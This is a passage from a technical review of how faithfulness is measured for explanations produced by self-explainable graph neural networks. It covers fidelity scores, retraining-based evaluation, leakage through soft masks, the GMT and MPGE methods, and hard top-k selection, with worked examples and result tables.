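The settings explain much of the contrast. RFid+ used a deletion probability of 0.3, and the corrected score used b equal to 30 per cent of the average graph. In a graph of average size with 100 edges, RFid+ deletes about nine edges from the smaller explanation and 27 from the larger one. The corrected score deletes 30 from each, which is all of the smaller explanation and a third of the larger one. The figures 18 and 54 are therefore estimates of different quantities, and only whether each score rises or falls as the explanation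 grows is informative.

Fid− has the opposite bias. Tai and colleagues note that an explanation with many redundant edges can easily get a good Fid−, since it keeps most of the model's original input. In the extreme case, the whole graph gets an ideal Fid− and an ideal Fid+. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) introduced RFid− and RFid+ in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, but they concede that these measures do not solve this problem.

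But a low necessity score does not always indicate redundant edges. In their work on SMGNN, Azzolin and colleagues prove that for some tasks the smallest explanations have a faithfulness of zero. In the biphenyl example, either ring is enough and neither is necessary, so a one-ring explanation has a necessity of zero, which makes the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity zero too.

### Graphs that the model has never seen

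All of these measures run the model on altered graphs, and the model may respond to the alteration itself. Zheng and colleagues give the example of the nitro group, which accounts for just two edges in their molecular data. Computing Fid− means running the model on those two edges alone, although it was trained on whole molecules. A wrong answer could mean either that the nitro group was not the reason for the original prediction or that the model cannot handle a graph with two edges.

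*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) found signs of the second problem. In a plot of the vectors computed by a GIN model, the explanations of toxic molecules lay closer to non-toxic molecules, and the model labelled these fragments non-toxic. The paper also scored the marked subgraphs themselves for faithfulness. They got only about 0.5 on all but one of the data sets that had them. On a version of MNIST with two digits, the best score went to a deliberately wrong explanation that selected everything except the marked part. On BA-2Motifs, it went to random edge scores.

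One response is to alter the graph less. Fid− deletes the entire complement, but RFid− can keep 90 per cent of it, and RFid+ can delete just 10 per cent of the explanation. The altered graph then resembles the training graphs. If the test deletes too little, however, the prediction hardly changes for any explanation, and the score can't be used to distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

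To check these settings, Zheng and colleagues removed some edges from the known motif, added others from elsewhere, and tested whether the score got worse as the subgraph moved further from the motif. A perfect necessity score would have a rank correlation of −1 with that distance. For a GCN on the molecules, the correlation was −0.19 for Fid+ and −1.00 for RFid+. On BA-2Motifs, the two were much closer, at −0.92 for Fid+ and −1.00 for RFid+. With GIN on one of the node classification tasks, both measures had a correlation of +1.00, the opposite of the ideal.

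The test assumes that the model relies on the motif, which is what a faithfulness measure is supposed to determine. It also computed each correlation at a fixed rate of added edges, so it could not show that RFid+ does not account for redundancy. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) proposes a similar compromise as a standard, which is to draw many random subgraphs that contain the explanation and count how often the model still predicts the same label.

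Amara and colleagues chose to retrain instead. Their procedure, GInX-Eval, works as follows:

1. Train a GNN and rank the edges of every graph by their explanation scores.
2. Remove the top 10 per cent of edges from all training and test graphs.
3. Train the model further on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
5. Repeat with 20 per cent, 30 per cent and so on.

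The retrained model has seen graphs with missing edges, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed edges carried information. The researchers confirmed this on a synthetic data set with house and grid motifs. When they removed background edges first, accuracy fell without retraining, even though the motifs were still there, but stayed level with retraining. When they removed the motifs first, accuracy dropped sharply after the first 10 per cent.

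Under this procedure, removing edges at random did at least as much damage as removing the edges that PGExplainer and several other post hoc methods ranked highest. But on every data set except Benzene, random removal also did about as much damage as removing the marked subgraph. A measure that barely distinguishes the marked subgraph from random edges is a poor basis for ranking explainers. Amara and colleagues suggest that informative edges depend on each other, so losing a few at random is enough to spoil the rest.

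A deeper objection is that retraining produces a different model. Suppose a model has learned to recognise the ladder in Spurious-Motif, and its explanation correctly shows the ladder. Once the ladders are removed, further training can teach the model to use the house instead. Accuracy then stays high, so the procedure rates a faithful explanation as uninformative. GInX-Eval measures how much information the edges contain about the label, which depends on the data as much as on the model. The GInX-Eval paper recommends the method for validating other measures and checking marked subgraphs, partly because each level of removal requires a new round of training.

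The paper also compares two ways of removing edges. Hard removal takes them out of the graph, while soft removal sets their weights to zero. On MUTAG, removing 90 per cent of edges in order of the marked explanation reduced accuracy by about 10 per cent with soft removal and by 28 per cent with hard removal. Elsewhere the paper gives the hard figure as 0.18, still well above the soft one. The models in this experiment could still learn from edges with zero weight. In one of the two architectures, the layer adds a transformed edge weight to the neighbour's vector before passing it on, so a weight of zero does not stop the message.

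### An early test against random subgraphs

A faithfulness score also needs a baseline. In one of the first tests of self-explainable GNNs, Christiansen and colleagues (2023) compared each model's explanation with a random subgraph of the same size from the same graph. If both score equally well, the model's selection has contributed nothing.

The four models tested were GISST, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN. GISST scores edges under a size penalty. The other three compare the input with prototypes, which are stored representations of training examples, and then trace the best matches back to a part of the graph. The datasets were the original MUTAG (188 molecules), BBBP (2,039 molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier), and the synthetic BA-2Motifs and BAMultiShapes. The label in BAMultiShapes depends on whether exactly two of three motifs are present. Each result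 is an average over five runs. ProtGNN failed to learn the two synthetic tasks, which left 14 combinations of model and dataset.

By Fid−, the model's explanation beat the random subgraph in 11 of the 14. By Fid+, it did so in only seven. Some individual results for the first version of PIGNN and for GISST show how far apart the cases were:

| Model and data | Fid−, explanation | Fid−, random | Fid+, explanation | Fid+, random |
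|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN on BBBP | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GISST on BBBP | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| GISST on BA-2Motifs | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| PIGNN on BA-2Motifs | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

In the last row, PIGNN classified every test graph correctly. Yet deleting its explanation changed the prediction for only 1 per cent of graphs, and keeping only the explanation changed it for 59 per cent. The same model had the best Fid− on BBBP, so a good result on one task is little reason to expect a good result on another.

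The random scores of exactly 0.50 may be an artifact, because BA-2Motifs has two equally common classes. If a model gives every damaged graph the same label, half of its predictions change regardless of what the test removed, and both Fid− and Fid+ equal 0.5. A Fid+ of about 0.5 on this data set, including GISST's 0.51, may therefore result from unfamiliar inputs rather than from removing a necessary explanation.

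The study was small, and some standard deviations were as large as 0.30. Three of its four models derive the subgraph from prototypes, and Christiansen and colleagues suggest that this step loses accuracy even when the prototypes describe the model's reasoning. The results are therefore weaker evidence about models such as GSAT, in which the classifier runs on the masked graph itself. They still show that a self-explainable design does not guarantee faithfulness, and that a score means little without a random baseline.

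### Plausible subgraphs that are not faithful

Because the faithfulness measures have so many problems, Tai and colleagues rely mainly on the AUC against human-annotated subgraphs. They report Fid− for completeness, but argue that it is biased towards redundant explanations and that trustworthy annotations are more direct evidence. Annotations are direct evidence of plausibility, but they are not evidence that the model uses the marked part.

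Azzolin and colleagues demonstrated the difference in their 2026 paper by building it into models on purpose. They added a term to the loss that pushes the extractor's scores towards 1 on a subgraph of their choice and towards 0 everywhere else. When they chose the human-marked subgraph, the models learned to output highly plausible explanations while also relying on attributes that did not appear in them. Any comparison with the annotations would have rated these models as excellent. (With explanations chosen to be irrelevant to the task, several of the faithfulness measures failed to notice as well.)

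Plausibility can mislead even without manipulation, as research on domain invariance shows. A model is domain-invariant if its predictions do not depend on features that vary between data sources, such as the base in Motif2. Models like CIGA and LECI are designed to achieve this by extracting the subgraph that stays the same, here the motif, and predicting from it. Researchers usually judge these models by how closely the extracted subgraph matches the motif.

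Azzolin and colleagues prove that even when the extractor always selects exactly the house, the prediction still depends on the base (the rest of the graph) if the house is not strictly sufficient. By definition, some change to the base then alters the output. This can happen if a soft mask lets weak messages from a ladder through to the classifier.

They also derive a bound on how differently a model can perform on familiar and unfamiliar data:

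| E_known[ p(y | G) ] − E_new[ p(y | G) ] | ≤ k₁ · T + k₂ · F + S

The left side is the difference in the average probability the model gives to the correct label. T and F measure how far the extracted subgraph differs from the invariant one in its edges and features, respectively, and S is the Suf value from above. All three are summed over both kinds of data. The constants k₁ and k₂ limit how much the output can change when edges or features change. Even if T and F are zero, S can allow a large difference.

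A bound only limits what is possible, so it was compared with results from nine trained models (LECI, CIGA and GSAT on three synthetic data sets each). The drop from known to new data had a correlation of −0.83 with the sum of faithfulness and plausibility (p = 0.01) when measured in probability, and −0.74 when measured in accuracy. Models with higher combined scores tended to lose less on new data, which fits the theory, but nine points from three architectures are limited evidence, and a correlation with the sum cannot isolate the contribution of faithfulness. Comparing CIGA with GSAT addresses that contribution more directly. CIGA's subgraphs tended to match the motif better than GSAT's but be less sufficient, and the two models lost about equally on new data, so CIGA's greater plausibility evidently did not make it more robust.

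### Strict faithfulness in ordinary and modular GNNs

An explanation is strictly faithful if every change to it affects the output and no change to its complement does. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for many ordinary GNNs, the only strictly faithful explanation is useless.

The result concerns injective GNNs, which never give the same output for two different inputs. This is desirable because a network can't distinguish two graphs that it maps to the same vector. But it also means that every change to the graph changes the output. In the row A–B–C, for example, deleting the edge B–C lowered the pooled sum from 16 to 10. If an explanation leaves out even one edge, deleting that edge changes the output, perhaps only from 0.900 to 0.899, so the explanation is not strictly sufficient. The only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's label is therefore the whole graph. For a single node's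 label in a network with L rounds, it is everything within L steps of that node. These explanations are the same for every injective network with the same number of rounds, so they don't help explain what a particular network has learned.

The proof depends on counting every change in the probabilities. If only a change of predicted label counts, a small subgraph can get a perfect score, because a shift from 0.900 to 0.899 does not change the label. One can also accept an explanation that is much smaller than the graph and faithful enough, though not perfectly faithful. The theorem rules out only a perfect score for a small explanation of an injective network.

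A modular GNN, with a separate extractor and classifier, can in principle have all three, because the classifier need not be sensitive to the whole graph. Suppose the extractor selects the same R however the complement changes, and the classifier receives only R. Changes to the complement then cannot affect the output, so R is strictly sufficient. If the classifier is also injective, any change to R changes the output, so R is strictly necessary. R can be as small as a single motif.

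Azzolin and colleagues regard this as a conceptual blueprint more than a working design. It requires an extractor that reads the entire graph but never changes its selection when the complement changes. If the selection changes, the classifier gets a different input and its prediction can change, even if no information leaks past the mask. The blueprint also requires scores of exactly zero outside R, which GSAT, GISST and LECI do not produce.

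## Soft masks: what the classifier still receives

Under a soft mask, an edge with a weight of 0.1 still delivers a tenth of its message. The classifier therefore receives the whole graph at varying strength, while a reader usually sees only the highest-scoring edges.

Take the row A–B–C again, with starting values of 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the extractor gives A–B a weight of 0.9 and B–C a weight of 0.1, and the reader sees only A–B. One round of message passing gives:

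- A: 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8
- B: 2 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.3
- C: 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.2

The pooled sum is 10.3, and 41 per cent of it comes from C, which is outside the displayed subgraph. If C starts at 5 instead of 4, the sum rises by 1.1. Only 0.1 of this increase passes through the weak edge to B. The other 1.0 is the increase in C's own value, which the sum includes regardless of the edge's weight.

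### How the complement gets past the mask

Azzolin and colleagues trace such leaks to four features of these models: non-zero weights, node vectors computed before masking, a final sum over all nodes, and aggregation between nodes that are not neighbours.

Background edges can hold most of a soft mask's total weight because there are so many of them, even when each weighs less than an explanation edge. In a 30-edge graph with a six-edge house as the explanation, GSAT may leave the 24 background edges with weights near 0.7. These add up to about 16.8, compared with 6 for the house, so almost three quarters of the total weight lies outside the explanation. GSAT's random sampling discourages the classifier from relying on the background edges, but the classifier still receives their messages.

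The second leak happens before the mask exists. If the classifier starts from the vectors that the extractor computed on the whole graph, rather than from the raw features, the nodes that the mask keeps already contain information from the complement. In the row, one unmasked round gives B a value of 7, of which 4 came from C. Deleting C and the edge B–C afterwards leaves B at 7, so even a perfect hard mask would not stop the leak. Giving the classifier the raw input features prevents it. Most of the models that Azzolin and colleagues examined already do this, but CIGA has versions with and without it, and researchers choose between them by cross-validation.

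The same problem affects methods such as CAL that swap the complement's internal vectors instead of the complement itself. The swap cannot remove information from the complement that has already mixed into the explanation's vectors. Azzolin and colleagues therefore swap complements in the input graph when they measure sufficiency, although this is slow for large graphs.

To reduce the leak through the final sum, they multiply each node's vector by the average score of its edges before pooling, a step they call an explanation readout. In the row, the factors are 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for C, and C's share of the sum falls from 41 to 9 per cent, so the leak is smaller but still present. The readout also halves B's vector, even though B belongs to the displayed edge, because B's other edge has a low score. If a model's background scores stay near 0.7, the readout shrinks the background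 nodes' vectors by only 30 per cent.

Finally, some GNNs add a virtual node connected to every real node so information can cross a large graph in two steps. C's value can then reach A through the virtual node even if the mask sets B–C to zero. Removing the virtual node and keeping all aggregation local prevents this. GSAT, CIGA and LECI all have versions with and without a virtual node.

### What the repairs achieved

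Azzolin and colleagues retrained several models with each repair the models lacked and measured accuracy and faithfulness over five seeds. The results below are for graphs with new bases (Motif2) or new colours (CMNIST). Accuracy is in per cent, and the combined faithfulness score is multiplied by 100. A dash means they report no result.

| Model | Motif2 accuracy | Motif2 faithfulness | CMNIST accuracy | CMNIST faithfulness |
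|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 85 | 58 | 26 | 48 |
| LECI, explanation readout | 86 | 59 | 58 | 58 |
| LECI, local aggregation | – | – | 46 | 57 |
| CIGA | 46 | 38 | 23 | 36 |
| CIGA, explanation readout | 45 | 54 | 23 | 43 |
| CIGA, raw features | 53 | 49 | 13 | 49 |
| CIGA, local aggregation | – | – | 30 | 41 |
| CIGA, all three | 47 | 39 | 23 | 50 |
| GSAT | 75 | 58 | 25 | 48 |
| GSAT, explanation readout | 59 | 60 | 30 | 48 |
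| GSAT, local aggregation | – | – | 27 | 46 |

The explanation readout is the repair with the most evidence behind it. Across these and several other data sets, it improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases, left it unchanged in four and reduced it in one. The reduction was for RAGE, a self-explainable GNN from 2023, which fell from 63 to 55 on a data set similar to Motif2. The largest improvement was 16 points, for CIGA on Motif2. Half of the improvements were between one and four points, and some were well within the variation between seeds, so the count of 10 makes the repair look stronger than it is.

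For LECI on CMNIST, the readout also raised accuracy from 26 to 58 per cent. For GSAT on Motif2, accuracy fell from 75 to 59 per cent while faithfulness barely changed. Azzolin and colleagues regard such a loss as a natural effect of making a model follow a poor explanation. GSAT's masks overlapped with the true motif by only about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier that had been using helpful information from outside the explanation would be less accurate without that information.

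Using raw features raised CIGA's faithfulness on both data sets, by 11 and 13 points, but its accuracy on CMNIST fell to 13 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten digits. Local aggregation improved faithfulness and accuracy for both LECI and CIGA but slightly reduced GSAT's faithfulness.

Combining the repairs did not reliably preserve their individual gains. On Motif2, the readout and raw features each made CIGA much more faithful, but the version with all the repairs scored 39, one point above the original. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that combining repairs generally helps when each one helps by itself, but this result is a clear exception.

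Results were harder to improve on two data sets, LBAPcore (molecules) and SST2 (sentences). The readout reduced faithfulness in four of six cases on these data sets, and CIGA's faithfulness on LBAPcore dropped from 33 to 9. Raw features were even more harmful, reducing CIGA's accuracy from 69 to 49 on LBAPcore and from 76 to 55 on SST2, which has only two classes. The reason may be that LECI and GSAT gave almost every edge the same score, as histograms of the scores show, leaving no small explanation for the classifier to use.

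Azzolin and colleagues also tried forcing scores to exactly 0 or 1, but with this repair, as with the others, changing the complement can still change what the extractor selects.

### Averaging the graph or averaging the predictions

GSAT uses each edge's sampling probability as its weight when it makes a prediction, as *i-WiViG* (2025), a paper on GNNs for images, describes. This creates another problem. If the scores are probabilities, the prediction should be an average over the subgraphs that they could produce. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, call this average the subgraph multilinear extension:

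F(a; G) = Σ g(R) · Π a(e) · Π (1 − a(e))

The sum runs over all subgraphs R of G, and g(R) is the classifier's prediction from R. The first product runs over the edges in R, the second runs over the edges left out, and a(e) is the score of edge e. Their product is the probability of drawing exactly R. The function is "multilinear" because it is linear in each score when the others stay fixed.

A graph with 30 edges has more than a billion possible subgraphs, so averaging the classifier's predictions over all of them directly is impractical. Soft-mask models instead run the classifier once, on a graph with each edge weighted by its score. This weighted graph is the average of the possible subgraphs, but the classifier's prediction for it generally differs from the average of its predictions for those subgraphs.

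The smallest example has two nodes, P and Q, joined by one edge with a score of 0.5. P starts at 1 and Q at 0. The GNN has two linear layers, each of which replaces every node's value with the weighted sum of its neighbours' values. P's value travels to Q in the first layer and back to P in the second.

- With the soft mask, Q receives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and P then receives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- With sampling, the edge is present half the time and P gets back 1. The other half of the time it is absent and P gets back 0. The average is 0.5.

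For a score of a, the soft mask gives a² and sampling gives a, so the gap is

a − a² = a(1 − a)

When a message crosses the same edge twice, the gap between the soft mask and the average over samples is largest at a score of 0.5 and is zero only at 0 and 1. At GSAT's default resting value of 0.7, the soft mask gives 0.49 and sampling averages 0.7. Deeper networks can widen the gap because a message can cross the same edge more often. After four crossings, a score of 0.5 contributes 0.06 with the soft mask and 0.5 on average over samples. A message that crosses two different edges once each causes no gap in a linear GNN, since both methods multiply the two scores.

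Chen and colleagues prove that a linear GNN with more than one layer cannot match the sampled average when scores lie strictly between 0 and 1. Real classifiers are also nonlinear, which can create a gap even when no edge is crossed more than once. Suppose a classifier outputs "house" when the combined weight of two edges exceeds 1.5, and both edges have a score of 0.74. The soft total is 1.48, so the classifier outputs "cycle". With sampling, both edges are present in 0.74 × 0.74 = 55 per cent of subgraphs, so the classifier outputs "house" more often than "cycle".

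A classifier trained on weighted graphs can learn to predict well from them, but the scores are hard to interpret because the model did not compute its prediction from subgraphs sampled with those scores as probabilities. Chen and colleagues argue that this mismatch also harms the extractor, which learns its scores from a loss based on the soft prediction. GSAT's random sampling during training does not fully avoid the problem, since the sampled weights can also lie between 0 and 1.

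### Counterfactual fidelity

To measure the consequences, Chen and colleagues define counterfactual fidelity. A model has (δ, ε)-counterfactual fidelity if its predictions for two graphs differ by at least εδ whenever the true label probabilities differ by at least δ. They measure these differences by total variation distance, which for two labels is the difference in the probability of either one. For example, with δ = 0.6 and ε = 0.5, two graphs whose true probabilities differ by 0.6 must get predictions at least 0.3 apart.

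Nobody can check every pair of graphs, so they estimate a simpler quantity:

1. Take the trained model's edge scores before the sigmoid, and compute their mean and standard deviation.
2. Draw a random score for each edge from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and apply the sigmoid.
3. Run the classifier with this random mask and measure how far the prediction moves.
4. Repeat with new random masks and average the distances.

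If a model gives "house" a probability of 0.9, and three random masks give 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.3. An estimate near zero is a bad sign because the classifier would have made almost the same prediction whichever edges had the high scores.

On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, GSAT's estimate was a third to a half of that for a model that averaged predictions over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs. GSAT's predictions therefore depended less on where the high scores fell in its mask, even though those scores agreed almost perfectly with the marked subgraphs.

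High values are harder to interpret. A random mask changes the weights of both the explanation and the complement, so the prediction may change because the classifier relied on the explanation, because it relied on the complement, or because it is sensitive to any unusual mask. The measure can identify a mask that has little effect on the prediction, but it can't show that the classifier relied on the highlighted edges rather than the others.

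The supporting theorem would apply equally to an accurate model with a soft mask, because its argument uses only the accuracy of the predictions. Chen and colleagues show that a model whose predictions are always within ε of the true label probabilities has (δ, 1 − 2ε/δ)-counterfactual fidelity. For example, if two true distributions are 0.6 apart and each prediction is off by at most 0.1, the predictions must be at least 0.4 apart.

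### GMT

Chen and colleagues built a model called GMT (Graph Multilinear neT) to bring the prediction closer to the sampled average. It has two versions.

GMT-lin applies the mask in only one round of message passing and leaves the other rounds unweighted. In the two-node example, the edge then contributes a instead of a². This reduces the averaging error, removing the gap for a linear GNN. However, the unweighted rounds can carry messages from the complement at full strength, which risks more leakage.

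GMT-sam draws several hard subgraphs according to the edge scores, runs the classifier on each and averages the predictions. It computes the prediction from the hard values and the gradient from a smooth approximation, so that gradient descent still works. After training, Chen and colleagues freeze the extractor and train a new classifier on its output, so that the final model no longer needs repeated sampling. If the new classifier receives the weighted graph, as their notation suggests, the complement can affect the prediction again.

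They prove that the sampled average becomes more accurate with more samples. With t samples and C classes, the error is at most εC/2 with probability at least 1 − exp(−tε²/4). For two classes, about 300 samples guarantee an error of at most 0.2 with 95 per cent probability. In practice, explanation quality levelled off after a moderate number of samples, and too many could make training harder.

The table compares GMT-sam with GSAT, both built on GIN.

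| Data set | GSAT, explanation AUC | GMT-sam, explanation AUC | GSAT, accuracy | GMT-sam, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 98.9 | 99.6 | – | – |
| MNIST-75sp | 80.5 | 86.5 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | 74.5 | 85.5 | 47.5 | 60.1 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.7 | 73.0 | 84.7 | 43.6 | 54.3 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | 65.3 | 73.5 | 45.4 | 55.8 |

GMT-sam's gains over GSAT are largest on Spurious-Motif, where GSAT leaves the most room for improvement. At b = 0.5, GMT-sam's AUC was about 11 points higher than GSAT's and about seven points higher than that of DIR, the best older model, which scored 78.2. With PNA, another GNN architecture, GMT-sam improved on GSAT's AUC by 4.6 to 8.4 points across the three versions of Spurious-Motif.

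Most of the gain in accuracy appears only after retraining the classifier. At b = 0.5, GMT-sam's original classifier scored 46.9 per cent, slightly below GSAT's 47.5. After retraining, GMT-sam scored 60.1 and GSAT scored 46.5. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that sampling produces a better extractor, but the first classifier also learns misleading correlations during training. A new classifier can avoid them by starting from the finished extractor.

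Results were more mixed on four data sets of points in space, including particle collisions and protein binding. GMT-lin often had the better explanations. On SynMol, its explanation AUC was 96.2, compared with 93.9 for GMT-sam and 89.2 for LRI, an earlier model by some of GSAT's authors. But on Tau3Mu, a particle physics task, GMT-lin's prediction AUC was 82.6, below LRI's 86.4.

GMT-sam also took longer to train than GSAT. On MNIST-75sp, training took about six hours, similar to DIR, although it made final predictions about as fast as other models.

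The gains in AUC show that GMT's explanations are more plausible. The evidence that they are also more faithful rests mainly on counterfactual fidelity.

### From soft scores to a displayed subgraph

Showing an explanation to a person requires turning the soft scores into a set of edges, usually by applying a cutoff or keeping the top k edges. The classifier made its prediction from the weighted graph, and this conversion does not check what the classifier would predict from the displayed edges alone.

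In the row at the start of this section, the weighted graph gave a sum of 10.3. The displayed subgraph, A–B, gives 3 for each node and a sum of 6. If the last layer assigns one label to sums above 8 and another to sums below 8, the displayed subgraph gets a different label from the one it is meant to explain.

*Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (2022) treats an unchanged output as a basic requirement for subgraph explanations and finds that existing methods usually do not guarantee it. The paper covers post hoc explainers, where such a failure is less surprising. With a self-explainable GNN, a reader might reasonably assume that the displayed edges produced the prediction.

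The displayed edges can also look quite different from what the AUC suggests. On Spurious-Motif at b = 0.5, Chen and colleagues found that 47 per cent of the five highest-scoring edges belonged to the motif for GSAT, and 57 per cent for GMT-sam. GMT-sam's top five therefore contained fewer than three motif edges on average, despite its AUC of 85.5. GMT-sam ranked the edges better than GSAT, but its masks were no more concentrated (both had an entropy of 4.7), so it was no clearer where to set the cutoff.

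Azzolin and colleagues found that the published code for LECI and GSAT included a step to average the scores of an edge's two directions, but the step had no effect. An edge could therefore have a weight of 0.9 one way and 0.2 the other, which a drawing with one line per edge cannot show. Fixing the averaging left overall performance similar but changed some individual results a lot. LECI's accuracy fell from 54 to 41 per cent on one data set and rose from 81 to 85 per cent on another.

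They also found that when several edges had the same score, the top-k routine sometimes returned the first and sometimes the last. In synthetic data the motif's edges usually come last in the edge list, so the list's order could raise or lower a model's plausibility score. They switched to a routine that breaks ties consistently and shuffled the edges of each graph.

### Checking the hard subgraph directly

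One solution is to run the model on the subgraph before displaying it. *MPGE* (Sarvmaili, October 2026) does this for post hoc explanations of molecular predictions. It first learns a soft mask for a frozen GCN and uses the mask only to rank the edges. It then builds hard subgraphs in ranked order and runs the GCN on each one.

To find a supporting subgraph, the method keeps the top edge, then the top two, and so on. It stops at the first subgraph that keeps the original label and at least 80 per cent of that label's original probability. To find a counterfactual, it deletes edges one by one until the label changes, up to eight edges and roughly a third of the graph. If no tested deletion changes the label, it reports a failure instead of showing a subgraph that does not meet the definition.

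Sarvmaili compared this search with a fixed cutoff of 0.5 applied to the same soft masks. The test used 24 molecules from each data set and three trained models, or 72 cases per data set. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the deletions changed the label. AIDS and COX2_MD are two more molecule data sets. The last column shows results for the same search with edges in random order.

| Data set | Learned scores, cutoff at 0.5 | Learned ranking, with search | Random ranking, with search |
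|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 16.7 | 54.2 | 26.4 |
| Mutagenicity | 9.7 | 63.9 | 19.4 |
| AIDS | 1.4 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| COX2_MD | 0.0 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| BBBP | 15.3 | 65.3 | 11.1 |

The search has a built-in advantage because it can test several subgraphs, while the cutoff produces only one. Even so, it is striking that random edges with a check (the random column) changed the label more often than learned scores with a cutoff on three of the five data sets. The middle column shows that the learned scores contained useful information, but the cutoff discarded much of it.

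The choice of cutoff can also distort comparisons between explainers. On BBBP, an older method called CF² changed the label in 2.8 per cent of cases with its own cutoff. Applying MPGE's search to the same scores raised this to 63.9 per cent, almost as high as MPGE's own rate. Comparing the original outputs would have suggested that the learned scores caused the difference, when almost all of it came from how each method selected a subgraph from those scores.

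Checking the hard subgraph still leaves one of the earlier leaks, because MPGE removes edges but keeps every node, and the GCN includes each node's own features in every round. Sarvmaili tested how much this matters by removing all the edges. Depending on the data set, the model kept its label and at least 80 per cent of its confidence in 48.6 to 91.7 per cent of cases. In those cases, an explanation with one or two edges can pass the check even though the prediction needs no edges.

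The check also does not single out one subgraph, because many different sets of edges can preserve the same prediction. When Sarvmaili repeated the search with different random seeds for the same molecule and model, the supporting subgraphs had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.06 to 0.42.

A reader who sees a few highlighted bonds will probably take the explanation to be those bonds and the atoms they join. Sarvmaili tested this interpretation by removing every node not touching a selected edge. The prediction then met the same standard in only 37.5 per cent of cases on MUTAG and at most 61.1 per cent on any data set. The GCN had trained on whole molecules, so unfamiliar inputs may explain some of these failures. A self-explainable GNN trains on masked graphs and might do better. But if its mask is soft, its classifier may never have trained on a graph with the complement completely removed.

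## Hard top-k selection and its effect on stability

A hard mask removes the low-scoring edges from the graph, which stops the weak messages that a soft mask lets through. The classifier then passes messages only along the edges shown to the reader. But the model has to cut off the ranking somewhere, and two edges with almost equal scores can end up on opposite sides of the cutoff.

### An early argument for hard masks

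Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021) argued in *Zorro* that people struggle to interpret soft masks and do better with a plain list of what matters. Their post hoc explainer, Zorro, returns such a list of nodes and features.

Measurements in the Zorro paper support the complaint about soft masks. The paper scales each mask to sum to 1 and computes its entropy, which for a hard mask that keeps n items is the natural logarithm of n. The tests include Cora, a citation network in which every paper has 1,433 features. There, the feature masks of GNNExplainer, an early soft-mask method, had an average entropy of 7.27. This is the logarithm of 1,433, the highest possible value, so the masks gave practically every feature the same weight. The stricter version of Zorro averaged 2.69 for a GCN, the entropy of a hard mask that keeps about 15 features.

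Funke and colleagues tested whether the selected items were enough to preserve the GCN's prediction by keeping their values and replacing all others with random ones. The prediction stayed the same 97 per cent of the time for Zorro and 71 per cent for GNNExplainer. Zorro's lead is expected because it optimises this figure directly, but it also led by 100 to 89 per cent when they set the unselected values to zero instead.

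Funke and colleagues call an explanation "stable" if the prediction holds under such random changes. This is a form of sufficiency, not agreement between subgraphs. They found that a single prediction could have several explanations that passed this test but had no elements in common. A hard mask that passes may therefore be only one of several that would.

Zorro builds an explanation by adding one node or feature at a time until the prediction stays the same under 85 or 98 per cent of the random changes, so the explanation's size is not fixed in advance. It runs the model 100 times for each candidate. That would be very slow inside a training loop, so self-explainable GNNs set the size by a simpler rule.

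### Count, share and threshold

Suppose a graph has four edges with scores of 0.90, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.20. A model can turn these scores into a hard mask in several ways:

- **Count:** keep the k highest-scoring edges. With k = 2, the model keeps the edges at 0.90 and 0.61.
- **Share:** keep a fixed percentage of each graph's edges. A share of 50 per cent keeps two edges here and 20 in a graph with 40 edges.
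- **Threshold:** keep every edge above a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.5 keeps three edges here.

Selecting a fixed number or share of edges depends only on how their scores rank. If retraining raises every score by 0.1, the selected set stays the same, whereas selection by a fixed threshold may add new edges. A threshold also has to suit the scale of the scores. GSAT's background edges score near 0.7 by default, so a cutoff of 0.5 would select almost the whole graph.

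A threshold can return a large subgraph for one graph and nothing for another, whereas selecting a fixed number or share of edges always returns something. For a molecule without a benzene ring, where the right explanation is that no part stands out, a model with k = 6 still highlights six bonds.

Setting k as a share of the edges also ties the size of the explanation to the size of the background. A six-edge house is 40 per cent of a graph with 15 edges but only 12 per cent of one with 50. At a share of 40 per cent, the explanation for the larger graph must include 14 edges besides the house, although the evidence is the same in both graphs.

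### Training through a selection that has no slope

Gradient descent adjusts each score according to how the loss responds to a slight change in it, but under top-k selection a slight change usually has no effect on the loss. With k = 2, the four scores above give the mask 1, 1, 0, 0. Raising the third score from 0.60 to 0.605 leaves the mask, the prediction and the loss unchanged. Raising it to 0.62 selects the third edge instead of the second, and the loss jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it gives the extractor no information about which edges it should have kept.

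A straight-through estimate computes the prediction from the hard mask but computes the gradient as if the mask values were the scores. Suppose the loss has a slope of −0.4 with respect to the third edge's mask value, so including that edge would lower the loss. The estimate applies this slope to the edge's score, and a step size of 0.1 raises the score from 0.60 to 0.64. This puts it above the second edge's score, so on the next pass the model keeps the third edge instead of the second.

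Training a hard mask by gradient descent works badly when the classifier needs two missing edges together. In a linear GNN, a message that crosses two edges with mask values a and b is multiplied by ab, and the slope of ab with respect to a is b. If both edges have a soft value of 0.3, each slope is 0.3 and both scores can rise. If a hard mask sets both values to 0, both slopes are 0, so this message provides no gradient to raise either score, even though including both edges would help.

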